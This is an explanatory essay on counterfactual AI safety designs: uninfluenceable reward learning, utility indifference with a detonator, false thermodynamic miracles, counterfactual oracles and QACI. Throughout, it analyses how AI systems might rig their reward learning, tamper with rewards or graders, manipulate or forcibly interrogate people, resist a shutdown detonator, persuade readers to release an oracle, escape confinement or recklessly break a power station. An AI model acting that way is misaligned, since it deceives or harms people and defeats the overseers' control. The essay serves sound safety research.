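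Riggable learning can also lead an agent to make a choice that is worse under every reward function. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either career. The robot that can pick its career still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking her is the worse choice under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to lose reward on every reward function at once. They also proved that any riggable process leads to such a choice if the rewards are suitably relabelled.

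### Making any process uninfluenceable

The remedy in the 2020 paper works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy π and define the correct reward in each environment as whatever the process would have learned there if the agent had followed π:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h), summed over all complete histories h

The agent's own observations then matter only as evidence about which environment it is in. Stratified learning is an example of this, where the sheet of paper is the learning process and inaction is the default.

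Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the grid with the money and the stethoscope. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. There were 36 situations, one for each combination of the 12 squares and the robot's three possible beliefs (banker, doctor or undecided). The robot moved at random 10% of the time while it trained, and each attempt lasted at most ten steps. The researchers repeated every set-up 1,000 times.

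The counterfactual robot's default policy was to walk east three times, which took it to its mother, so its correct career was whichever one she would have named. The researchers judged the ordinary robot by the same standard.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot, by its own score | Ordinary robot, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
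| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both robots become bankers, but the counterfactual robot goes straight to the money and saves four steps. In the third case, the father stands closer, so the ordinary robot asks him. The counterfactual robot loses 0.2 by walking further to ask the mother, but it does about twice as well by the mother's standard.

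These numbers show that the method works as defined. They are weaker evidence that it finds the right goal, because the default policy also determined which goal counted as right. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct, and the ordinary robot would have done perfectly well in the third case. A default of doing nothing would have been useless, because a robot that never moves never asks anybody, so its correct reward would have stayed evenly split. In the sheet example, inaction works as a default only because people write an answer whether or not the AI is running.

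The robot also knew in advance how its world worked and what it meant to ask a parent. Somebody would have to define "asking" and "parent" for a real AI, which Armstrong and colleagues left aside as a separate problem.

### What the agent still has a reason to do

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same construction with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs that also mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to change something to get more reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward.

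The diagram for the counterfactual method includes most of its parts twice. One copy shows what happens when the agent acts, and the other shows what would have happened under a safe default policy. The rewards depend on the actual state of the world, but the reward function comes from the hypothetical copy. No arrow leads from the agent's actions into that copy, so the agent can't gain anything by trying to change the reward function.

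It can still gain from the actual reward function, as evidence. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the only reason such an agent has to influence it is to make it a better guide to its hypothetical counterpart. Their argument needs three assumptions:

- The actual reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world.
- It carries no information about how the world works.
- Rewards depend only on the state of the world and not on what the actual reward function says at the time.

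The first assumption could easily fail for the sheet of paper. If people who read "u" on the sheet start collecting materials useful for u, an AI that is already working for u has a reason to write "u" there, even though writing it doesn't change the AI's goal.

They illustrated the method with a grid in which a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the robot is initially rewarded for rocks by mistake. The user corrects the mistake if the robot visits, and the robot can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain squares. An ordinary robot does best by making both rocks and diamonds earn reward and then collecting everything. A counterfactual robot whose default is to go to the user and stay there can predict that the user would have corrected the reward, so it collects diamonds.

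The remaining incentive, to get better evidence, is mostly welcome, because it leads the AI to investigate carefully what people would have chosen. But Everitt and colleagues warned that the AI might interrogate people by force. In the sheet example, the answer is worth 2 units, so the AI would accept any method of questioning that lost it less than that. Only a penalty for such methods in both u and v would stop it.

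They compared this with direct learning, in which the AI treats people's true preferences as hidden and everything people say as evidence of them. Direct learning needs an assumption about how people's statements depend on their preferences. The AI can't check that assumption against data, because nobody observes the true preferences. In the counterfactual method, the AI predicts what people would have written on a sheet. Writing on a sheet is an ordinary event, and the AI can study its causes in the actual world, provided that they work the same way in the switched-off world. This is an advantage of the counterfactual method, although both methods can take a great deal of computing.

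### When people object to what they see

Sometimes people change their minds after writing on the sheet. The method takes a change into account if they would have made it without the AI, because the AI works for whatever they would have settled on in its absence. It ignores changes that happen only because of what the AI has done.

Suppose the AI correctly works out that people would have written v, and the most efficient way to produce v turns out to involve draining a lake. People see the empty lake and rewrite the sheet to say u. In the switched-off world nobody drained the lake, so people there still want v. The AI therefore carries on, and has no reason to follow the correction people most need to make.

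Armstrong tried to get round this by separating people's underlying personalities, which the AI doesn't affect, from their reactions to it. That didn't help, because the AI would still calculate what those personalities would have led to under the default policy, where there was nothing to react to. He suspected that the difficulty was fundamental, because a causal graph represents both learning from an AI's behaviour and being manipulated by it as an arrow from the AI to people's opinions.

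Everitt and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their version and suggested a fix. The AI could use the counterfactual method to learn its goal, but plan as though nobody would ever change the method. If the counterfactual goal caused trouble, people could then replace the method, for instance with one that obeys the current reward function, and the AI would have no reason to stop them. But because the AI would gain nothing from protecting the method, it wouldn't guard it against accidents either.

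Armstrong and colleagues were less hopeful about a learning process that people can modify while it runs, which they wrote "will almost certainly be riggable". Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get a great deal right in advance.

### Influence without a motive

An AI can still influence people after its reason to do so is removed. In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, researchers who developed the causal diagrams agreed that an agent might change something as a side effect of pursuing its real objective.

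Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, measured such a side effect. They marked part of the world, such as people's preferences, as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default policy. The methods of Armstrong and colleagues and of Everitt and colleagues are special cases of this approach.

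They tried it on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. With ordinary training, the system shifted users' preferences a lot. When they scored it on the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, the shift was smaller and the recommendations were about as accurate. Some shift remained because a system that predicts people's tastes well shows them the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation that alone is enough to strengthen those tastes. Even random recommendations caused some change.

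Farquhar and colleagues concluded that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. They knew of no general way to prove this, and noted that earlier work had relied on the same assumption without saying so. They also pointed out that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects the method needs, because nobody can observe the same person in both worlds. An agent has to make further assumptions or use a simulator that can run both.

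A goal-reading design takes its goal from the switched-off world, so its side effects on people's opinions don't change the goal. But they can leave the people who live with the results holding different opinions from the people who set the goal.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of that gap, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never gets round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then find that he hates it. Without the assistant's influence, he would go on wanting to be a poet. An assistant that serves the wishes he would have in the switched-off world therefore pushes the actual Derek into poetry and keeps him there. In the paper's model, he then rates his life at −10 in every time step.

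Their formula follows a person's changing views over time instead of reading one final answer. If θ stands for a state of mind and R_θ for the way a person in that state judges events, the AI maximises

Σ P(θ at time t | AI inactive) × R_θ(what happens at time t), summed over all t and θ

This avoids fixing people's views at the start. But it gives up any improvement people could make only with the AI's help, which would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues compared it with seven other ways of handling changing preferences and found that each one either encouraged unwanted influence or was too cautious to be of much use. One of the cautious methods lets the AI act only if every version of the person would prefer that to inaction, and in several of their examples the AI never acts.

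*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related objection to judging AI systems only by whether they satisfy people's expressed preferences. Such a test can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they come to want.

### Is the hypothetical any easier than long reflection?

Armstrong also applied the method to goals in ordinary language, an idea he called counterfactual do-what-I-mean. Given an instruction such as "increase human happiness", the AI would follow the meaning that a pure learning algorithm would have arrived at. A pure learner has no motive to favour a reading that is easy to satisfy, but an AI that also acts on the instruction might have one.

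He saw two drawbacks. First, the learning algorithm has to be good. Among other things, it must not change how people understand the words or always choose the simplest reading. Second, people don't yet know what "happiness" should mean in circumstances far from their own, so the algorithm would have to go beyond anything it could learn from them.

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the motivation for the approach. She divided the problem into defining "what we mean" precisely and building an AI that can estimate the result with limited computing power. Christiano's proposal already offered a definition, based on a simulated person who deliberates at length. Armstrong answered that his own version did not need such an ideal setting. Taylor still doubted that estimating what a learning algorithm would infer from people in a situation that never happens was easier than estimating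 what people would decide if they thought for a very long time.

This objection gets stronger the longer the switched-off world has to run. If people are going to write one letter on a sheet within the hour, Armstrong's hypothetical is clearly easier than simulated deliberation. The people exist, the AI knows their recent history, and an hour is too short for the two worlds to drift far apart. If the goal is what a whole society would settle on after fifty years, the AI has to predict fifty years of history that nobody will ever observe, while its own activity makes the actual world a steadily worse guide to that history. Simulated deliberation at least takes place under controlled conditions, which the AI doesn't have when it predicts the switched-off world.

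Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* had a similar disagreement. One thought that people don't yet have preferences about the distant future that are detailed enough to act on, and form them only through reflection. Another replied that these preferences are already implicit in the way people's brains work. Armstrong answered that modest goals come out the same in many hypothetical situations, while ambitious ones depend heavily on which situation the designers choose. Designers can therefore get a firm answer from the switched-off world about whether people want the kitchen cleaned, but a much less firm one about what should become of humanity.

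### Changing a question instead of stopping the AI

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) uses a short hypothetical. A small program first generates a large file of random text and sends it to a person, who reads it, thinks for a day and sends back a reply. The main part of the AI starts only after that. Its goal depends on what the person would have replied if the file had contained a different text, such as a request for a formal description of human values.

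One day is too short for that, so the plan chains many hypothetical days together. Each day's reply becomes the next day's file, and the person improves on it until a reply begins with an agreed phrase that marks it as final.

Leake and Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, wrote the plan out as mathematics. The AI must first find the file within a complete description of the physical world. To do this, it considers pairs of programs. One program separates a state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other rebuilds the world with a different text in the file. The AI gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one. To find the reply, it looks in the altered world's future for a text that carries a code computed from both the question and the answer. The AI reads the final reply as a formula for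 scoring its possible actions, and looks for an action with a high score.

Both designs take the goal from people whom the AI had no chance to influence. With the event E, the designers remove the AI and let a whole society carry on, while QACI replaces the contents of one file and works out how one person's day would have gone. That day really took place, with a meaningless file, so the AI has good evidence about the person, the room and the computer. The new text could even have arisen by chance, since a random file of n bits has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ of containing any particular text. Leake and Persson's programs insert the text directly, which is an intervention, rather than conditioning on that chance.

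The short interval answers part of Taylor's objection, because one day is easier to predict than fifty years of history. But if an AI has to predict a chain of ten thousand such days, each building on the last, it is still predicting a long deliberation.

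## Designs in which only the worlds where the event happened count

Unlike a goal-reading AI, an event-only AI starts with a goal, a utility function u. But u counts only in worlds where E happened. In every other world, the AI's utility is a constant C, whatever it does.

For an action a, let E[u | E, a] be the utility the AI expects if E happens. Its expected utility is then

(1 − ε) × C + ε × E[u | E, a]

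The first term is the same for every action, so the AI can rank its actions by

ε × E[u | E, a]

and because ε is positive and also the same for every action, this gives the same ranking as

E[u | E, a]

So the AI chooses whatever would be best if E were certain to happen, however small ε is and whatever the value of C. But the AI must be unable to change ε. Otherwise, if C is 0 and the AI expects 10 units of u given E, each percentage point it adds to the chance of E raises its expected utility by 0.1, so it will try to make E happen.

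Armstrong and O'Rourke, who call this effective disbelief, proved the equivalence for any event the agent can't rig. They compare it to a bet. Someone who is sure that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows that the coin is fair will do the same, without changing that belief, if nothing they do affects their reward after heads, because they then can't lose anything by betting on tails.

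One example is a robot that should give concert wristbands only to customers who are old enough. Staff pick one customer in a hundred at random, check that customer's identity card, correct the wristband if it is wrong and penalise the robot for the mistake. Under the robot's original reward, these checks are too rare to stop it from giving everybody a wristband. If its reward varies only for the customers staff check, it behaves as if they checked everybody, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough. It treats unchecked customers the same way because it can't tell in advance whom the staff will pick.

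| | Goal-reading design | Event-only design |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal comes from | People's decisions in the switched-off world | The designers, who choose u |
| Where the AI's actions can change its score | The actual world | Only worlds where E happened |
| Why the AI is useful in the actual world | It is working for people there | What it does for the sake of the other worlds is also useful there |

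### Compensating an AI for being blown up

Event-only designs grew out of utility indifference, Armstrong's 2010 proposal for the AI with the detonator. For each possible history up to the quantum measurement, the AI compares the average utility of the worlds where the explosives go off with the average of those where they don't. It then adjusts the utility of every world w in which they go off:

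adjusted utility of w = u(w) − average with explosion + average without explosion

Suppose the averages are 1 with an explosion and 8 without. Adding 7 units to every world with an explosion makes both groups average 8, so the AI has no reason to prevent the explosion or to cause it. Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions before the measurement don't depend on the probability of an explosion. Even if the designers set that probability at 99%, the AI would plan as if the explosives would never go off. An AI that decided to turn on people would probably leave the detonator alone, since seizing it would complicate the plan and add ways to fail.

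The adjustment works even on a utility function that nobody understands, because the designers need only the two averages. If they have a cruder version of the function that they do understand, they can use it to check that the averages still match. Armstrong was less confident about an AI that rewrites itself. He expected it to keep the adjustment unless it had an outside reason to drop it, such as another agent that had sworn to blow up any AI that had one. But the AI might also place a higher value on betraying people in worlds where the measurement never takes place, which would defeat the purpose of the adjustment.

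### False thermodynamic miracles

In 2015, Armstrong used the same idea to make an AI behave as if something were almost certain while correctly believing it to be almost impossible.

Armstrong's example has two AIs. A wire runs through a noisy gas to the second AI, which starts only if it receives a 100-digit binary "ON" code and erases itself if it receives any other string. Very rarely, the gas replaces the signal with 100 random digits. Armstrong called this a thermodynamic miracle because it requires a coincidence among a great many molecules. This miracle is the event E, and the first AI's utility varies only in worlds where it happened.

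The designers send the "ON" code. The first AI knows this, and knows that the code will almost certainly get through. If E happened, however, the digits that arrive are random, and the chance that they spell "ON" is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. With ε at one in a billion, the possibilities are:

| What happens on the wire | Probability | Second AI | Can the first AI's actions change its utility? |
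|---|---|---|---|
| The code gets through untouched | About 0.999999999 | Starts | No |
| The gas replaces it with a different string | About 10^−9 | Erases itself | Yes |
| The gas replaces it with the same code by chance | About 8 × 10^−40 | Starts | Yes |

Suppose the first AI can prepare a message for the second, which uses up 1 unit but will bring in a million units if the second AI starts. An ordinary AI would prepare it. For the event-only AI, the message is worth 1,000,000 × 8 × 10^−31, or about 8 × 10^−25 units, so it doesn't prepare it. It acts as if the signal had failed, although it would answer correctly if asked whether the signal got through.

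Then the first AI sees the "ON" code arrive. Either nothing disturbed the signal, or the gas replaced it with an identical one. Only the second possibility affects the AI's score, so it acts as if that coincidence had happened and starts planning for a world with a second AI. The coincidence is the "false miracle" in Armstrong's name for the design, since the people who built the wire know that the gas almost certainly did nothing.

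The AI could predict this reversal but had no reason to prepare for it, because the chance that it would have to change its plans was almost 1 overall but only 2^−100 in the worlds that count.

The AI keeps acting after it sees the code arrive, though one commenter expected it to stop because its actions would no longer matter. It continues for as long as it gives the coincidence any probability above zero. But if a sensor in the gas proved that E hadn't happened, every action would have the same utility, C, so the design would give the AI no reason to prefer one over another.

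Another commenter asked how this differs from giving the AI a false belief, since either way it acts on the chance that something very strange has happened. The agent that ruled out Kennedy's assassination had to explain away the evidence, which distorted its predictions. An event-only AI accepts the evidence, so its predictions stay normal even though its choices are odd.

Armstrong also described a version without the gas. A program calculates the probability the AI assigns to each of the 2^100 possible strings and sends the least probable one, or the first in order if several tie. The program won't send any string the AI considers more likely than another, so the AI should consider them all equally likely. The designers know that the program will then send 100 zeros, but the AI can't use that knowledge, because if it considered that string more likely than the others, the program would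 send a different one. Armstrong preferred the version with gas, because the AI might get around the program's restrictions or fail to assign exactly equal probabilities.

### What happens in the worlds that don't count

A commenter on the 2015 design objected that such an AI would sacrifice anything in worlds without E for a gain in worlds with E, and would try to escape if people confined it.

Suppose the AI can gain 1 unit of u given E by running a city's power station until it breaks down. If ε is one in a billion, this raises the AI's expected utility by a billionth of a unit. If E does not happen, the blackout does not lower the AI's utility, which is C whether or not the lights are on. So the AI breaks the power station, and the city almost certainly loses its electricity for no benefit.

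A defender of the design replied that it was meant only to show how an AI would behave if it held a false belief, not to confine one, and that an AI that really held the belief would want to escape just as much. That is correct, but it doesn't make the behaviour safer. An AI that is sure E will happen is reckless about every other possibility, and an event-only AI is just as reckless even though it knows E might not happen.

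The danger depends on how much the AI can do. It breaks the power station because this does some good in worlds where E happened. If all it can do is give an answer, and E deletes the answer before it has any effect, the AI can't gain anything outside the machine in those worlds either.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, applied this to question-answering AIs, or oracles. They assume a worst case in which at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the AI, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle clever enough to find that answer will give it.

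A counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about a number F that someone can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. A random event E decides, with a small probability ε, whether to erase the answer.
4. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

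The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if E happened and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by stating the average it really expects. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 scores −25 on average, while 10 and 20 each score −50.

The best answer is therefore the value of F that the oracle expects given E. If E happens, nobody sees the answer, so F doesn't depend on it. If E doesn't happen, people see the answer, but the reward is 0 whatever it says. So an oracle that cares only about its reward for the current question gains nothing from steering its readers, and giving a wrong answer to get itself released would lower its expected reward.

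*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) calls the two cases "read mode" and "reward mode" and draws a causal graph for each. In reward mode, no arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two cases in one diagram with two copies of the world, one with readers and one without. The reward depends only on the copy without readers.

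Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When E erased the prediction, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When the public saw the prediction, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6.

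The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict profits in a world without its predictions. An oracle rewarded on its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If the public had reacted differently, there might have been several such self-confirming predictions.

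The example also shows how much the answers depend on what people do after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment whenever E happens, or the automatic system will have nothing to compare the answer with. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer, when they wanted to know what would happen with no answer.

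Christiano asked whether the oracle needed a reward at all. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Armstrong replied that a plain predictor would be enough. The predictor receives a record of past observations, with a special mark wherever E erased a prediction, and predicts the next observation assuming that the mark comes next. People can also run the predictor without that assumption. A large gap between the two predictions suggests that reading the prediction could change the outcome a lot.

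### Erasures as training examples

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the design in ordinary machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a system makes a prediction, compares it with the correct answer (the label), and adjusts itself to reduce the error. In these terms, "E erased the answer" just means "this question became a training example".

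Three features make such a system a counterfactual oracle. People may look at the question when they produce the label, but nobody may see the oracle's prediction until the label is ready. The oracle also never stops learning, so it can adapt as the world changes. Finally, chance picks the training examples after the oracle has answered. If the oracle can't predict which questions will be picked, it can't answer those differently from the rest, so its good behaviour in training should carry over to use. Christiano had described the same arrangement under the name "counterfactual oversight".

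This reading makes the oracle much less exotic, since companies could build one with existing methods. It also gives the oracle the usual problems of machine learning, and Wei Dai thought it wrong or misleading to call the design safe without qualification.

### Will it care only about the current question?

The argument for safety depends on the oracle valuing only its score on one question. A critic pointed out that a clever oracle would expect a nearly identical successor to face a similar question after it shuts down. If it wanted the successor to do well, it would have a reason to escape. Defenders replied that the designers choose what the oracle values, so they can make it value only the current reward.

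Designers choose how a system is trained and have to hope that the right values result. Ofer, one of Wei Dai's commenters, imagined an algorithm that leaves a model alone when it succeeds at a question and scrambles it completely when it fails. After a long run, the surviving model will be one that keeps succeeding, and it may do so by using its answers to make later questions easier. Christiano replied that this algorithm selects for success over many questions, whereas most common methods are known to settle, at least roughly, on doing well within a single question. Ofer agreed about gradient descent, the standard method, which makes small adjustments to reduce the current error, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms.

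Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, was more worried about gradient descent. An agent that cares about the future in general may be simpler than one that cares only about the current question, and training might find the simpler one first. Wei Dai thought that further training would correct this, because any effort spent on later questions would make the current answer worse. That holds only if the answer does get worse. If an oracle gives the best possible answer to each question while it waits for a chance to do something else, its training error will be no higher than that of an oracle that cares only about the current question.

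Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the restriction to the whole training process. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its published predictions. They also rule out choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they performed after release, which could have the same effect as Ofer's algorithm. They prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by a factor for how far training might favour them by accident. This limit is useful only if both numbers are small, which they argue for but don't prove.

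*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also says counterfactual oracles are potentially much safer than ones that predict what will happen after people read the answer. But it says the safest kind, which ignores every connection between its predictions and the world, is unlikely to arise by default, and it identifies no training method that would make that kind more likely.

### Who marks the answers?

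Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a capable enough oracle might tamper with the automatic system, since that system is a physical machine in the same world. The designers, he argued, would still be running something that looks for ways to hurt them. Wei Dai first answered that a system which only measures the distance between two numbers offers very little to attack. Christiano added that gradient descent wouldn't train the oracle to tamper, although the oracle might learn to do so for other reasons.

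Wei Dai then pointed out that training might produce an oracle that wants its answer to be close to the real share price and doesn't care what the marking machine records. Such an oracle could still break out and change the share price. The designers need an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it might have on the facts, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

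Some critics didn't know what kind of AI the design was for, and at least one defender admitted to the same confusion. Many of the precautions seem excessive for an improved version of today's systems, but if the AI is a superintelligence, it is hard to see why people could trust a storage device to contain its answer for three months. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent but assume that it can't manipulate the marking system, so their model leaves out the hardest engineering problem.

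### The price of rare erasures

A goal-reading AI only has to reason about E, but an oracle that learns from erasures needs erasures to actually happen. If it has to see 1,000 erased questions before its answers are useful, and ε is one in a billion, people have to ask about a trillion questions first. If ε is one in a hundred, about 100,000 questions are enough, but people lose one answer in a hundred.

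A critic added that giving the oracle a reward of 0 on almost every question, whatever it says, could do harm. A learning system might conclude that its answers never matter. It might also try random answers early on and happen to give one that persuades its readers to release it.

A simple solution to the first problem is to skip the learning step whenever people read the answer. The oracle can also learn most of what it needs from past data before anyone uses it, so erasures only need to correct it as the world changes. On the second problem, another commenter pointed out that almost no random string of text would persuade anybody. The risk is greater if the oracle already writes fluently, but nothing in its training pushes it towards persuasive answers.

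### An answer about the wrong world

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction, which may not be what its readers want to know. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone has read the answer, the assumption behind it is plainly false. In the experiment, the oracle told the public that a company would make 6, and the company made 7.8.

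Heitzig would rather have the oracle predict what will happen after people read the answer, but then several answers may confirm themselves. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. An answer of 0.1 would keep investors away and an answer of 0.9 would attract them, so either would turn out to be right. By choosing between them, the oracle would decide the company's future. He therefore has it report a set of values determined by a fixed rule, which leaves it no choice. In simple cases, the set runs from what would happen without an answer to the value that repeated predictions would settle on. For the company in the experiment, that range is 6 to 10.5.

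Another solution is to ask the oracle what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) uses the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If officials order social distancing whenever the forecast is bad, and distancing always works, a bad forecast prevents the outbreak and a good one allows it, so no single forecast can be right. But an oracle can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

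*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) keeps the counterfactual question but doesn't actually erase any outputs. People ask the AI to assume that its output will be deleted, and a second copy of the AI judges whether showing people the answer would do harm. If the assumption contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could count as correct. Real erasures avoid this problem because they supply examples of the situation the AI is asked to assume.

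### Asking an oracle what people would write

To define values, the designers want a prediction about a world without the AI's influence. In the sheet-of-paper example, they could ask a counterfactual oracle how likely people are to write u. When E erases the answer, no one sees it before writing on the sheet, and the automatic system reads the sheet. The oracle's best answer is 0.2, the weight that stratified learning gives to u. An event-only oracle could therefore supply the goal for a separate AI to act on.

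E would have to stop the oracle and also keep the second AI off. If the second AI started up as usual after an erasure, it could influence what people wrote, and the oracle would correctly predict the result of that influence.

The designers could ask a more ambitious question, such as what a panel would conclude after spending a year on what an AI should value. With ε at one in a thousand, a panel would have to do the work for only about one in every thousand such questions. When Armstrong ran a contest for the best questions to ask an oracle, the best entries for this design also asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the most useful came from Wei Dai.

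The oracle would still need to be good at predicting panels, and each erased question would take a year to mark. If people wanted to know what humanity would decide after fifty years of reflection, they would wait fifty years for the first mark. Wei Dai also warned that an oracle which can't predict people exactly might approximate them with something human-like with different values. Such an error would be limited in a single probability, but readers might not notice it in a long treatise on ethics.

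Unlike a goal-reading AI, an oracle lets people read the result before anything acts on it, and they can ignore the result if they think the panel would have been wrong. But by then they have read an argument that could change their minds, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from persuading them.

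## How people in the switched-off world would differ from us

If E is random, people in the switched-off world are just like us until the branching time. Then they see the launch fail on their only attempt, after their engineers had told them to expect one failure in a billion attempts. Armstrong worried that they would go wild or turn the AI on again.

### Explaining a one-in-a-billion failure

Some loss of confidence would be reasonable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of an event, they assume that their own argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

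P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's argument looks solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure.

Now let X be the gas blocking the launch signal, with the same numbers. Once it has happened, the probability that the engineers' argument was flawed is

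0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999

So people who see the gas block the signal should be 99.9% sure that the engineers made a mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted.

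Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model of the particular case and its calculations. For the launch, the theory is the physics of gases, and the model describes one wire in one building. A loose connection that nobody put in the model is a much more likely explanation than a mistake in physics, so sensible people would have the wiring checked rather than doubt everything. The public might react less calmly, especially if the experts who said "one in a billion" also vouch for the safety of power stations.

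The same calculation applies when the AI conditions on E. It may start out thinking there is a 0.1% chance that the engineers' argument was flawed, but in the switched-off world it must raise that to 99.9%. E is then not quite independent of the past, because histories in which the engineers made a mistake are more likely to end in E. An arithmetic mistake has little to do with what people want from an AI, though one made by a rushed and careless company might have more. If the engineers had aimed for one in a thousand instead of one in a billion, the same flaw would not have made E any more likely, and the AI's estimate would have stayed at 0.1%. Designers can therefore make E as rare as they like only if they are sure they have calculated ε correctly.

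Even people who understood their situation could turn the AI on again, because they have spent years building it, it isn't damaged, and another failure looks very unlikely. But a relaunch would spoil a goal-reading design, because the people writing on the sheet would no longer be free of an AI's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure for the same reason.

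### An ordinary fault that looks the same

Armstrong addresses both reactions by giving the launch a second, much more likely way to fail. Suppose the signal passes through a relay that blocks it 1% of the time, and then through the gas, where E happens with a probability of one in a million. People can see that the AI didn't start, but they can't tell whether the relay or the gas caused the failure.

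Out of 100 million launches, the relay would stop 1 million. The other 99 million signals would reach the gas, which would stop 99 of them. People would see 1,000,099 failed launches in all, and 99.99% of those would be due to the relay. In general, if the relay blocks the signal with probability q,

P(relay failed | no launch) = q / (q + (1 − q) × ε)

The result rises to 99.99999% if ε is one in a billion but is only 91% if ε is one in a thousand, so the disguise works better when E is rarer.

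The AI's goal still refers only to worlds where the gas blocked the signal. But people in those worlds behave as if the relay had failed, because that is the right conclusion from their evidence. Nobody has to lie to them. They can know exactly how the switch works, as long as they never find out which part stopped the signal.

A failure with a 1% chance is unlucky, but it doesn't make anyone question physics, and it is likely enough to plan for. Preparations that would be worth $1 billion after a failed launch are worth up to $10 million in advance if the chance of failure is 1%, but only up to $1 if it is one in a billion. With the relay, people therefore have a reason to decide beforehand who will look after the machine, how long everyone must wait before trying again, and who will write on the sheet. Those decisions are part of the shared history, so the AI can read them instead of guessing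 how people would have organised themselves.

People also have to keep to the plan, which may be harder. After a failed launch, the AI in the actual world can do nothing for them, so they gain nothing by giving it a careful answer. They would have to wait, perhaps for years, when they could turn on their own machine in a minute. They may break a promise they made in advance unless a court or a government is prepared to enforce it.

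The relay has other drawbacks. Designers lose one launch in a hundred, and they have to carry out the plan each time. The secret also has to last as long as the deliberation. If an engineer opens the switch ten years later and finds the relay in perfect order, people will know that the gas blocked the signal, and the original problem will return. Designers might build the switch to destroy itself after every attempt, although that could look suspicious too.

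Armstrong also ruled out the method for cases where the failure itself is extremely dangerous. Designers have to let something that looks like E happen fairly often so that people get used to it. If only the AI is preventing a disaster, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the AI may be acceptable when a one-in-a-hundred chance is not.

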